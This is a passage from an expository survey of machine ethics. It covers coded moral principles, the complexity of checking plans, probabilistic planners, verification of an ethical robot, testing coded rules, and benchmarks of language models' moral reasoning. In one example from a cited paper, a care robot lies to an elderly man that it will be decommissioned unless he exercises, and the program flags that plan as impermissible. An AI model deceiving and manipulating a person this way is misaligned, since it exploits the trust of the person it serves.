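- Under do-no-harm, a plan is permissible if every bad fact in its final state would still hold whichever of the plan's actions the agent left out.
- Under double effect, a plan is permissible if none of its actions is bad in itself, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no bad fact is a means to the goal, and the final state has a value above zero.

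They apply these tests to the footbridge version of the trolley problem, in which the agent can save the five people only by pushing a large man off a bridge to his death on the track. The agent's goal is to keep the five alive. The facts have these values:

| | Pushing the man | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | 1 |
| The five people | 5 | −5 |
| Value of the final state | 4 | −4 |

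Utilitarianism permits only pushing. Do-no-harm forbids pushing, because the man would be alive if the agent had left that action out. It permits doing nothing, because a plan with no actions has nothing to leave out.

Double effect forbids pushing for two reasons. The programmer has marked pushing as bad in itself, and the man's death is a means to the goal. To test whether the death is a means, the program reruns the plan but deletes the man's death on the track from the effects of the push. He then stays on the bridge, the trolley hits the five, and the agent misses the goal. When the agent pulls a lever instead, the final states again have values of 4 and −4, but the five still survive when the program deletes the one person's death. That death is therefore a side effect, and double effect permits pulling the lever.

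The requirement of a value above zero resembles the principle of benefits versus costs, but the value of a state includes facts that the plan did not cause. Suppose there is no trolley and the agent pushes the man to his death anyway. The five people, who were never in danger, still contribute 5, so the final state has a value of 4 and meets the requirement. The 2017 code adds up only the consequences of the action and would give −1.

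### Leaving out parts of a plan

The do-no-harm test considers every combination of actions that the agent could have left out. Comparing the plan only with doing nothing would be simpler, but it would miss some harms. Suppose a patient is in pain, and a nurse gives a painkiller and then an antidote that brings the pain back. The patient ends up in pain, just as if the nurse had done nothing. Leaving out only the antidote would have avoided the pain, so the test forbids the plan.

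This thoroughness can have strange results. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg, Benninger (2018) built a planner for the do-no-harm test and tried it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added a train that crashes if a crate is on the tracks. In one example, the player walks past a crate on the tracks and pushes another crate onto its target. The train would also crash if the player did nothing. But if the player left out only the first step, the remaining steps would happen to push the first crate off the tracks. Under the test, the plan therefore counts as causing the crash.

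The verdict also depends on how the programmer writes the actions. If each step is written as "move right", the later steps still work when the player leaves out the first. If each step is written as "move from this square to that one", leaving out the first puts the player on the wrong square for the later steps, so the program skips them as impossible. It then finds no way to avoid the crash and permits the plan. Benninger treats this as an error, although someone who distinguishes causing harm from failing to prevent it might think it is the better verdict.

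Because only the final state counts, the test permits the heart operation. It would also permit a plan that injures someone painfully and then heals every injury. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact, such as "the patient has suffered harm", that stays true once it becomes true. But if the programmer also adds such a fact for stopping a heart, the test forbids the operation. The 2017 program handles temporary harm better because it adds up events. An injury counts even if a later event heals it, and a large enough benefit can outweigh the injury.

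Krarup and colleagues avoid checking combinations by keeping a record for each bad fact, which turns on when an action causes the fact and off when an action removes it. An ordinary planner then looks for a plan that reaches the goal without leaving any bad fact true while its record is on. This forbids the nurse's plan too, since the antidote causes pain and so turns on the record for pain. However, their model has no automatic events, so the programmer has to write delayed harms into the actions. For instance, the one person's death is a direct effect of pulling the lever. This brings back the problem that results written in beforehand become false when circumstances change.

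### How hard it is to check a plan

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory that a problem requires grows with the size of the problem. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. A customer who takes every ingredient that tastes good has to consider each one only once. But two good ingredients can taste terrible together, just as two harmless drugs can be fatal together, so a customer who wants the best salad has to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients give more than a billion combinations, which would take 34 years to consider at one per second.

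The possible states of the world multiply in the same way. Each additional yes-or-no fact in a model doubles the number of possible states, so a model with 20 facts has up to 1,048,576 states and one with 50 has up to about 1.13 quadrillion. A computer that checked a billion states per second would need about a thousandth of a second for the first model and 13 days for the second.

Lindner and colleagues prove how hard it is to check whether a given plan is permissible:

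| Principle | Difficulty of checking a plan | What the program has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology based on actions | Linear time | The label of each action |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | Combinations of omitted actions |
| No harm as a means | co-NP-complete | Combinations of deleted effects |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete | Combinations of deleted effects |
| Asimov's first law | PSPACE-complete | Whether any plan avoids each harm |
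| Utilitarianism | PSPACE-complete | Whether any plan reaches a better state |

Linear time means that a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all the others. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, which means that each fact added to the model can multiply the running time.

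To prove that utilitarianism is this hard, Lindner and colleagues start with any planning problem and add two facts, each worth 1, while everything else is worth 0. The agent can make the first fact true at any time, but can make the second true only after solving the original problem. A plan that makes only the first fact true has a value of 1, so it is permissible only if the agent cannot reach a value of 2, meaning that the original problem has no solution. Checking a plan under utilitarianism is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a planning problem can be solved, which is PSPACE-complete.

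A co-NP problem has a short proof whenever the answer is no. To show that a plan violates do-no-harm, it is enough to name one bad fact and one set of actions whose omission would have avoided it. Showing that a plan is permissible may require ruling out every such set. Most computer scientists believe that co-NP problems are easier than PSPACE-complete ones, but the known methods for the hardest co-NP problems still take exponential time in the worst case.

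Utilitarianism is hard to check because it requires comparing the final state with every other reachable state. Adding up the values in one final state is quick. Double effect is hard to check only because of its condition on means. The program can check the other conditions quickly, including the one that the final state have a positive value.

### What the three prescriptions cost

To apply the ban on purely detrimental actions or the principle of benefits versus costs, the program simulates one action and finds its consequences. For the ban, it then checks whether any consequence is good, and for benefits versus costs, it adds up their weights. If an action leads to 40 events, applying the rule itself takes about 40 steps. The same holds for a whole plan if the program traces causal chains instead of testing every combination of omissions. Both rules are absolute rather than comparative.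 *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) calls absolute evaluations "local" and comparative ones "global".

The principle of least bad consequence requires comparing actions, so the program also has to simulate the alternatives. This adds little computation in the treatment case, which needs only three simulations. But if the doctor could choose one of three treatments every day for ten days, there would be 59,049 plans, and over 20 days there would be about 3.5 billion.

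A search can sometimes avoid listing all the plans, but not in the worst case. Suppose the only bad fact is that some goal remains unreached, and everything else has a weight of zero. Doing nothing leaves the goal unreached, so the principle of least bad consequence forbids doing nothing if some plan reaches the goal, and permits it otherwise. Checking the principle on final states is therefore at least as hard as planning. Lindner and colleagues use the same construction for Asimov's first law.

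A programmer can reduce the amount of computation by comparing only a short list of plans. Lindner and colleagues mention a proposal by Dennis and colleagues (2016) to order plans by their worst ethical violations, which is close to the principle of least bad consequence. Comparing five plans this way takes little computation, but the best of the five may be much worse than a plan that isn't on the list.

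The two absolute rules save less work than they seem to, because checking a plan is easier than finding one. An agent with a goal still has to find a plan that reaches it, and planning is PSPACE-complete even without a moral rule. The rules save work because once the agent finds a plan that passes, it does not have to show that no better one exists.

### Why the published results differ

In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius report that Reynolds (2005) found that both consequentialism and deontology require exponential time in the worst case. They say this conflicts with the results of Lindner and colleagues, who found that deontology takes linear time.

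The results for utilitarianism do not really conflict, since known methods for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time too. The results for deontology differ because Reynolds asked about evaluating actions, while Lindner and colleagues asked about checking a finished plan in which someone has already labelled every action as good, bad or neutral. Although these labels are easy to read, they may be hard to produce.

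Stenseke includes more of this earlier work, such as applying general rules, interpreting moral terms, predicting what other agents will do, and learning from examples. With these tasks included, most of the problems that consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics pose are intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them grows too fast for large cases. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Imperfect ones could still find acceptable answers in reasonable time, and Stenseke treats the trade-off between the best answer and a feasible one as the main practical question.

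Stenseke and Balkenius measured this trade-off in a small experiment. Their programs faced ten situations repeatedly, and each possible action had a fixed value between −40 and 40 that a program could learn only by trying the action. One program tried every action and then compared all the stored values before each decision. Another took the first action it found with a positive value, much as an agent might use the principle of benefits versus costs. It was faster but got worse results. A third found the best action in each situation and stored it as a rule, and it did as well as the first program with a twentieth of the computation.

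This gives consequentialists a practical reason to follow rules when deciding, which Hooker recommends for other reasons. But the experiment suits stored rules unusually well, because the same situations recur and the values never change. The program that stores rules also has to try every action once, including any with a value of −40.

### Measured running times

A programmer cannot tell from worst-case results how long a particular case will take. Benninger timed several planners on four Sokoban puzzles. In all but the first, the player could run over a cat. The table compares an ordinary planner that ignores harm with two that apply do-no-harm. One of these two tests each partial plan during the search, and the other tests only plans that reach the goal. All three planners searched without an estimate of the distance to the goal.

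| Puzzle | Steps in the permissible plan | Ordinary planner | Testing goals only | Testing throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.001 s | 0.002 s | 0.571 s |
| 2 | 9 | 0.001 s | 0.035 s | 4.4 s |
| 3 | 22 | 0.001 s | 0.216 s | over 3,600 s |
| 4 | 22 | 0.001 s | 851 s | over 3,600 s |

The ordinary planner solved puzzles 3 and 4 in five steps by killing the cat.

Puzzle 4 is the same as puzzle 3 except for a train crash that the player cannot prevent, yet testing only the goals took almost 4,000 times as long. In puzzle 3, the permissible plan ends without any harm, so there is nothing to test. In puzzle 4, the program has to confirm that the crash would have happened whichever of the 4,194,304 combinations of the 22 steps the player left out. Impermissible plans cause little delay, because the program first tests doing nothing and usually finds at once that this would have avoided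 the harm.

The do-no-harm test is therefore slowest when the agent is innocent but something bad happens anyway. That would be common in a hospital, where some patients die whatever the doctor does. A programmer could leave out the harms that the agent cannot affect, but would have to know in advance which ones those are.

### From certain counts to probabilities

In the treatment case, Gamma kills exactly 30 of every 100 patients. If the figures are chances instead, each patient has a 50% chance of a cure, a 30% chance of death and a 20% chance of no change. The usual way to value such an action is its expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

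EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the value of that outcome. If a cure is worth 1 and a death −1, the expected values per patient are −0.05 for Alpha, 0.05 for Beta and 0.20 for Gamma. These are the totals from the exact counts divided by 100, so act utilitarianism and the principle of benefits versus costs give the same verdicts as they did with those counts.

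Uncertainty matters more for the ban on purely detrimental actions. Suppose one patient takes Gamma and dies, and nobody uses the organs. Judged by what happened, giving Gamma was purely detrimental. A programmer could instead judge the decision by its prospects, and count an action as purely detrimental only if it has no chance of doing any good. But this would make a weak rule even weaker, since an action with a one-in-a-million chance of helping somebody would pass.

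Expected value also leaves out how spread out the possible outcomes are. Suppose a doctor must give 100 patients one of three new drugs, and each drug either works or fails for the whole group.

| Drug | If it works | If it fails | Chance of failure | Expected value | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iota | 10 cured | – | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Kappa | 60 cured | 20 killed | 1% | 59.2 | −20 |
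| Sigma | 90 cured | 60 killed | 50% | 15 | −60 |

Expected value ranks Kappa first, then Sigma, then Iota. Maximin, which ranks actions by their worst possible results, puts Iota first, then Kappa, then Sigma. Both rankings are unattractive in places. Expected value puts Sigma above Iota despite Sigma's even chance of 60 deaths, while maximin puts Iota above Kappa, forgoing 50 likely cures because of a 1% risk.

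A compromise is to forbid an action if its chance of causing harm exceeds a limit. With a limit of 5%, the doctor may give Iota or Kappa but not Sigma. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that a limit of zero would be too restrictive, because it would rule out any action with the slightest chance of breaking a rule. But a higher limit would have to apply to the whole plan, not to each action separately. If the limit for each action is 1% and an agent takes 100 independent actions that each have a 0.9% chance of killing someone, every action is allowed, yet the chance of at least one death is about 60%.

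Expected value also requires all outcomes to have values on one scale. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, give the example of an injury worth −10 and a death worth −100, which makes ten injuries as bad as a death. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) raises a more basic objection to a proposal by Abel and colleagues, which treats ethical decisions as a reinforcement learning problem and counts the policy with the highest expected utility as the sensible one. Maximising expected reward does not by itself make a policy morally right, the paper argues, because the reward may not measure anything moral. A consequentialist can agree, and reply that whether the policy is right then depends on how outcomes are valued.

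### Hypothetical retrospection

Hansson proposed a different way of deciding under uncertainty, called hypothetical retrospection. The agent imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was a mistake, given what the agent knew when making it. Suppose someone can either take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If they toss the coin and lose, they can still defend the choice because the chance of winning was good, but if they take the apple, they cannot defend passing up that chance. They should therefore toss the coin.

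Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into a program. For each possible outcome of each action, the program creates an argument that the action was acceptable. An argument for another action attacks it if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the other outcome did not?
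2. Was this action more likely to violate the principle than the other action?

For utilitarianism, the questions become whether the other outcome has greater utility and whether the other action has greater expected utility. The program selects the action whose attacked outcomes have the lowest total probability.

The test case is an automated library that can recommend a book to a student who has an exam the next day. The library can identify the book as useful only because it has checked other students' borrowing records. If it recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it. The student has a 70% chance of passing after using the book and a 30% chance otherwise. There is also a 5% chance that the other students will find out that their records were used.

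The student's chance of passing is therefore 54% with the recommendation (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) and 30% without it. If passing is worth 1 and nothing else counts, the program recommends the book. It still recommends it if discovery is worth −1, because the expected utility is 0.49 with the recommendation and 0.30 without it. If discovery is worth −5, the expected utility of recommending the book falls to 0.29, which is below 0.30, so the program does not recommend it.

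In all three tests, the program chose the action with the higher expected utility. This must happen whenever utility is the only principle, the outcomes all use one scale, and one action has the highest expected utility. An action can come under attack only from one whose expected utility is at least as high, so nothing can attack the best action. Every other action has a lower expected utility, so at least one of its outcomes must be worse than an outcome of the best action, and that outcome comes under attack. For a pure act utilitarian, hypothetical retrospection therefore leads to the same choice as maximizing expected utility, with a different explanation.

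When do-no-harm applies alongside utility, Kappa is under attack only in the 1% of cases in which it kills people, because Iota would have killed nobody. Sigma is under attack in 50% of cases. Iota is always under attack, since the doctor could have cured far more patients by giving Kappa. The program therefore selects Kappa, as expected value does, but it also records that a safer drug was available.

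The method measures how likely a choice is to be open to criticism, but not how serious the criticism is. When Kolker and colleagues added a rule against misusing the borrowing records, recommending the book violated it in every outcome. Ignoring the book was open to criticism only if the student failed, which had a probability of 70%, so the program chose to ignore the book. It would have made the same choice with the same probabilities even if failing the exam had ruined the student's life and the misuse had been trivial.

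The program can also sort utilities into classes and give the higher class absolute priority, which avoids putting apples and holidays on one scale. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny chance of a holiday would then justify giving up a free apple every day for life. Harsanyi's continuity objection to maximin applies here too.

### Planning with several moral theories

The 2023 program compares single actions whose possible outcomes someone has already listed. In 2025, Kolker and colleagues extended the method to policies. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation that may arise, so later actions can depend on how earlier ones turned out. In their example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. He has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits. He could instead take insulin from the house of his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself.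 If he does, there is a 60% chance that both survive, 15% that only Hal dies, 15% that only Carla dies and 10% that both die.

If each death has a utility of −10, taking the insulin at once has an expected utility of −5. Waiting for both hours has an expected utility of −8.4, because Hal has a 16% chance of surviving. Act utilitarianism therefore favours stealing the insulin at once, while an absolute rule against stealing favours waiting. If the programmer ranks one theory above the other, the higher-ranked theory determines the choice.

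If the two theories have equal rank, the program uses hypothetical retrospection. Stealing can be criticized in every case because it always breaks the rule, while waiting can be criticized only in the 84% of cases in which Hal dies, so Hal should wait rather than steal. The method again treats a theft and a death alike.

Their formula also counts every attack separately. Taken literally, it gives stealing a score of 3 instead of 1, because waiting has three possible outcomes (Hal dies in the first hour, dies in the second, or survives) and each provides an argument against stealing. Dividing one of these outcomes into two would raise the score further. The coded principle of least bad consequence has the same weakness, because its verdict also depends on how the programmer divides events.

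The full planner first discards every policy that another policy matches or beats on every consideration, including cost, and then applies hypothetical retrospection to the rest. It also has a budget, so that an agent that can always do more good, such as an investment system that can keep giving to charity, still reaches its ordinary goal. Kolker and colleagues tested it on a longer version of Hal's problem, with 20 ten-minute steps, a chance of being caught and the option of leaving money for Carla. Each of the seven tests took 52 to 77 milliseconds on a laptop. When Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's, the planner chose a policy that put her at no risk.

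In one test, the planner chose a policy that involved stealing even though the rule against stealing had the same rank as Hal's and Carla's welfare. This may be because Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin, so he rarely lives long enough to steal it and the policy seldom breaks the rule.

Other planners treat uncertainty differently. Kolker and colleagues describe an approach by Grandi and colleagues that doesn't use probabilities. Its plans are based on optimistic or pessimistic assumptions about what other agents will do, or on avoiding blame. Another framework, for "ethically compliant" autonomous systems, maximises expected reward among the policies that satisfy a moral principle. This can leave no permissible policy, whereas hypothetical retrospection always selects the policy least open to criticism.

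All these planners need somebody to write down which facts are bad and which rules apply, and this takes human time as well as computer time. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a prototype that shares this work with a large language model. A person supplies the planning problem and broad principles such as beneficence or privacy. The model proposes specific rules, and the person reviews and ranks them before passing them to a planner. This could save much of the writing, but the reviewer still has to notice any missing rule. If actions are permitted by default, a planner would accept whatever the missing rule should have forbidden.

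## Testing a coded rule against the principle it stands for

A coded rule can go wrong because the program does not compute the rule as written, or because the rule does not express the principle the programmer had in mind. Software engineers call checking for the first problem verification and checking for the second validation. If a program permits Alpha because of a misspelled name, correcting the spelling solves the problem. If it permits Alpha because the principle of least bad consequence ignores cures, the code is working as intended, and anyone who dislikes the verdict has to reconsider the rule. A proof can show that a program computes a formula correctly, but not that the formula captures an idea stated in ordinary words.

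### Proofs about the causal program

Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their program for finding causes is sound (it reports only causes under their version of the NESS test) and complete (it reports all of them).

Their theorems hold only if the programmer writes each condition as a list of alternatives that contains no contradictions and in which no alternative implies another. The condition for the discharge into the lake has this form: speaker wastewater, or medicine wastewater together with a broken treatment facility. If the programmer instead wrote "speaker wastewater, or speaker wastewater together with a broken facility", the second alternative would be redundant, because speaker wastewater is enough by itself. The program would still report the broken facility as a cause of the discharge, although the definition excludes it.

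The theorems also cover only part of the framework. The program in the proofs contains the scenario, the description of the world, and the rules that simulate events and find causes, but no valuation or moral rules. The theorems therefore do not show that a program applies the principle of benefits versus costs correctly. They still help the programmer find mistakes, because if a verdict looks wrong, the programmer can assume that the causal rules follow their definition and check only the definition, the description of the case, the valuation and the moral rule.

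### Model checking a robot's choices

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield verified a program that makes the ethical choice itself in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). They started from a consequence engine built by Winfield and colleagues, which simulates each action available to a robot and filters out the worse ones. In the test scenario, people walk towards a hole, and the robot can divert them by getting in their way. The original design scores each outcome 0 if the person or robot is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the people are equally safe whatever the robot does, it can take any safe action. Otherwise it must choose an action with the least unsafe outcome for the people.

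Winfield and colleagues had tested the engine on small robots, with other robots playing the people. When one person was in danger, the robot always rescued them. With two in danger, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Trials like these cover only the runs that somebody carries out. Dennis and colleagues instead used model checking, in which software explores every possible execution of a system for one that violates a stated property. Their model checker works on systems written in Java, so they had to rewrite the engine. The checker also needs a finite number of states, so they replaced the physical space with a grid of 25 squares, with the hole in the centre. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each of two people has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

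The model checker confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not confirm that nobody falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person in danger. It did confirm the weaker property that a person never falls in if the robot believes they are in danger and believes it has a safe path to them. A second tool calculated that one person never falls in and that the other has a 0.71875 probability of falling in.

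The probability is high mostly because of the layout. The robot first moves to the far corner, the closest it can safely get to its goal, and from there the hole blocks its way to one of the people. Dennis and colleagues say the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares. They attribute the difference from the physical trials mainly to the crude grid. Their engine also follows the original design more closely than the robots' code, which scored each action by a weighted sum. The proof therefore applies to the model and gives only limited assurance about the robots.

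They got a more general result by removing the grid. They gave the engine four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. This makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 cases in all. The engine never selected an action that put a person in the hole unless every other action did too. It selected an action that put the robot in the hole only if every other action either did the same or harmed a person.

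This verifies that the engine follows its priorities, but those priorities may be wrong. For example, Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine cannot let a robot save itself from destruction by moving too close to someone.

A programmer could check the three prescriptions in a similar way. The ban on purely detrimental actions needs only four test cases, because its verdict depends only on whether an action has a bad consequence and whether it has a good one. The benefits-versus-costs rule is harder to check exhaustively because there is no limit to the possible weights, so the programmer would have to choose a range of weights to test or write a general proof.

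### Two faults in the printed rules

The rules that Berreby and colleagues printed in 2017 contain two faults that such checks could find. One is the naming error that disables the fourth condition of double effect. There are six published verdicts under that doctrine, one for each of the three treatments under each of the two valuations, and the error would change only the verdict on Alpha under helpfulness. Under the right to life, all three treatments have positive totals, so the condition would forbid nothing even with the correct name. A programmer who tested the rules only with the right to life would therefore have missed the error.

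The other fault is in rule utilitarianism, which forbids every action under a moral rule if their total weight is negative. With plainer names than the original, and without one redundant condition, the code is:

```
ruleWeight(Rule,N) :- instance(Action,Rule),
                      weightAct(Action,N).
ruleTotal(Rule,N)  :- rule(Rule), number(N),
                      N = #sum[ruleWeight(Rule,N1)=N1].
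```

The first line finds the weight `N` of each `Action` under the moral rule `Rule` but does not record which action the weight belongs to. Suppose three actions under one rule have weights of −5, −5 and 7. The two actions weighted −5 produce the same statement, `ruleWeight(Rule,-5)`, and the solver keeps only one copy of a statement. The sum is then −5 + 7 = 2, so the program permits all three actions. The correct total is −3, which would forbid them. With weights of 5, 5 and −7, the program would make the opposite mistake, forbidding the actions for a total of −2 when the correct total is 3.

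The square brackets after `#sum` do not prevent this, because the duplicate disappears before the addition begins. Including the action's name, as in `ruleWeight(Rule,Action,N)`, would fix the fault.

The treatment case cannot reveal this error. No two treatments have the same weight under either valuation, so the printed code gives the correct sum. A realistic example can therefore be a poor test. Programmers also need artificial cases designed to make a particular line fail, such as two actions with the same weight.

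### Changing the case and watching the verdict

Even a program without such faults may misstate the principle. This is difficult to test because there is no agreed list of correct verdicts. But people often know how a verdict should respond to a change in the case, even if they are unsure about the verdict itself. Software engineers call tests of this kind metamorphic testing. A short procedure for a coded moral rule has four steps:

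1. Replace the valuation with another reasonable one.
2. Split an event into several events, or merge several into one, without changing what happens to anybody.
3. Add a neutral option.
4. Add a trivial benefit to a harmful action.

The table shows how the verdicts change. The first three rows start from the treatment case under helpfulness. The last row adds a new drug that kills 20 patients and cures nobody, then changes it so that it also relieves one patient's headache, with a weight of 1.

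| Change | Ban on purely detrimental actions | Least bad consequence | Benefits versus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to life replaces helpfulness | None | None | Alpha becomes permissible |
| Each death becomes a separate event | None | Beta and Gamma become permissible | None |
| Treating nobody becomes an option | None | Alpha becomes impermissible | None |
| The new drug relieves a headache | The new drug becomes permissible | None | None |

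Before each test, the programmer should write down whether the principle, as ordinarily worded, gives a reason for the verdict to change. Splitting the deaths is no reason for a change, because every patient fares the same as before. The changed verdicts on Beta and Gamma therefore point to a fault in the coded rule, or at least to a missing convention about what counts as one event.

In the headache case, by contrast, the code follows the principle correctly, because the ban covers only actions whose consequences are purely bad and the drug now has a good one. Anyone who objects to the verdict is therefore objecting to the principle. The same is true of treating nobody, because the principle of least bad consequence tells the doctor to prefer an option in which nobody dies.

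The effect of changing the valuation is harder to interpret, because consequentialists expect different values to give different verdicts. Here, though, Alpha passes only because the rights valuation counts 65 patients who stay ill as 65 points of good. Few people who care about the right to life would accept that, so the programmer should suspect the valuation.

Another useful test is to multiply every weight by ten, which should leave all the verdicts the same. The 2017 code fails this test if the programmer has declared a range of numbers from −100 to 100. Alpha's cures and deaths would have weights of 150 and −200, both outside the range, so the program would ignore them and permit Alpha.

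### Programs that explain their verdicts

A program can make faults easier to find by giving the reasons for its verdicts. Krarup and colleagues compute sufficient and necessary reasons. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict. In their example, a deontological rule forbids any plan that contains a bad action, and two of a plan's three actions are bad. Either bad action is a sufficient reason to forbid the plan, so removing only one would not make it permissible. The program finds the necessary reasons by looking for the smallest set that includes something from every sufficient reason. Here that set contains both bad actions, so the user can see which actions to remove.

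The same method would help with the principle of least bad consequence. Gamma is impermissible because its worst consequence is worse than Alpha's, and also because it is worse than Beta's. If Alpha became unavailable, Gamma would still be impermissible, which a doctor who heard only about the comparison with Alpha might not expect.

People often want to know why a program chose one plan instead of another. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example based on the film *Robot & Frank*. A care robot wants an elderly man to exercise, so it tells him, falsely, that it will be decommissioned if he does not stay healthy. A supervisor suggests that the robot beg him instead. The program adds this suggestion to the planning problem as a constraint, finds a new plan and evaluates both plans. It then explains that the original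 plan is impermissible because lying is bad, and that the alternative is permissible because begging is not.

The 2022 version also lets the user ask about a different moral principle. If no plan that follows the suggestion satisfies the principle, the program drops the principle, finds a plan anyway and explains how that plan violates the principle.

These explanations are useful for testing because they describe the code accurately even when it is flawed. Under the rights valuation with an added right to property, the ban permits a drug that kills all 100 patients. The explanation would be that killing them is good for the right to property, and a reader would see at once that something was wrong.

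### Comparing programs with people's judgements

Krarup and colleagues tested whether explanations help people understand a robot's principle. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, excluding those who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Each participant read the robot's verdict on pulling the lever in the trolley problem, with a reason based on utilitarianism, do-no-harm or a deontological rule against inherently bad actions. About half also read the robot's verdict on not pulling it. The participants then predicted the robot's verdict on pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, regardless of their own views.

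Participants who read the utilitarian reason thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than the other groups did. The comparison with the deontological group is the most informative, because both groups read that pulling the lever was permissible. Among participants who read nothing about the alternative, these two groups differed only in the reason they read. Their predictions differed significantly, so they must have used the reason to make them. Also reading about the alternative made no statistically significant difference. Krarup and colleagues caution that they tested only a few principles on one moral dilemma.

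This experiment measured whether people understood the principle, not whether they agreed with it. A researcher who wanted people's own views could use the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected more than 40 million judgements about whom a self-driving car should save.

But agreement with the public is a poor test of whether code follows a principle. Many people who would pull the lever would refuse to push the man, although either action kills one person to save five. If a program applies act utilitarianism correctly, its verdict on pushing must differ from theirs. Critics may count this difference against act utilitarianism, and defenders may answer that people's intuitions are unreliable here, but the difference isn't evidence of an error in the code.

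Surveys are more useful for choosing a valuation. The principle of benefits versus costs does not determine how many cures make up for one death, so a programmer could reasonably ask patients.

### Language models that apply a principle

A user can apply a principle without coding it by stating it in words to a language model and asking for a judgement. *MoReBench* (2025) tests this approach with 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five moral theories, including Bentham's act utilitarianism. Experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning under each theory, and a language model used them to grade the reasoning of 14 models, including its own. The average score was 64.8% for act utilitarianism, 65.9% for Kantian deontology, 58.0% for virtue ethics and 56.7% for a theory based on self-interested agreement.

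These scores measure reasoning, not verdicts, so a model could lose marks and still choose the action the theory recommends. The grading was also imperfect, as the grader scored about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy in a separate check against human experts. The models tested were from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and newer ones may do better.

In the benchmark's larger set of scenarios, which does not prescribe a theory, some criteria test whether a model justifies how it trades off conflicting considerations. The models met 47.9% of these criteria on average according to the results table, but 41.5% according to the text. Either figure should concern anyone who wants a model to apply benefits versus costs, because that principle consists almost entirely of such trade-offs.

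Stating a principle can greatly affect a model's answers. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared ten prompts that expressed different ethical outlooks. With a one-sentence utilitarian prompt, the models chose to intervene in 82% of cases on average. Their answers conflicted with their explanations less than 6% of the time, compared with 14% for a deontological prompt. The other 18% of cases would all be mistakes only if intervening were always the utilitarian choice.

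An explanation may match an answer without having produced it. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 trolley-style cases without specifying which principle to follow. They rated the models' reasons from −1 (entirely deontological) to 1 (entirely consequentialist). They also scored how often the models saved the larger group, where 1 means always.

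| Order | Type of reasons | Saving the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first, then decision | 0.052 | 0.792 |
| Decision first, then reasons | 0.230 | 0.641 |

When the models decided before giving reasons, their reasons were more consequentialist, but their decisions saved fewer people. Samway and colleagues suggest that in this case the models may rely on patterns from their training and then construct a consequentialist justification. Krarup and colleagues compute reasons from the same formula that determines the verdict, which avoids this problem.

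A model's answers can also depend on the wording of the question. A study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl suggested that OpenAI's newer reasoning models were more utilitarian than its older ones. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the study with four models and four wordings of each dilemma. On the trolley problem, the apparent difference disappeared when the wording removed the effects of framing and memorisation. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, then gave utilitarian answers 99–100% of the time, as the reasoning models did. Rewording a dilemma is much like splitting an event in a coded model, because both change the description but not the facts.

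### Language models that write the input for a solver

Another possibility is to let a language model describe the case and leave the logic to a solver. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses Gemma-4 31B to find moral dilemmas in a text and write them as constraints for Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of statements can all be true. The prompt calls for the facts of the situation and two competing duties, which should be mutually exclusive where possible.

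For the treatment case, the model might write one duty as "give Gamma" and the other as "do not give Gamma". Z3 would correctly find that the doctor cannot fulfil both. It would find the same even if Gamma killed nobody, because the conflict comes from how the model wrote the duties. Z3 can detect a contradiction in the model's description, but not a death the model left out or a cure it invented.

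The prompt also calls only for true-or-false statements. These would be enough for the ban on purely detrimental actions if the model also marked each consequence as good or bad, but the benefits-versus-costs principle would need weights as well.

A true description can still lead to the wrong verdict. If a language model wrote the input for the 2017 program, it could enter Gamma's deaths as one event or as 30. Both would be true, but entering every treatment's deaths one by one would make Gamma permissible under the principle of least bad consequence. In the planning prototype of Zhong and colleagues, a person reviews what the model proposes, but a reviewer who looked only for false or missing facts would not catch this problem.
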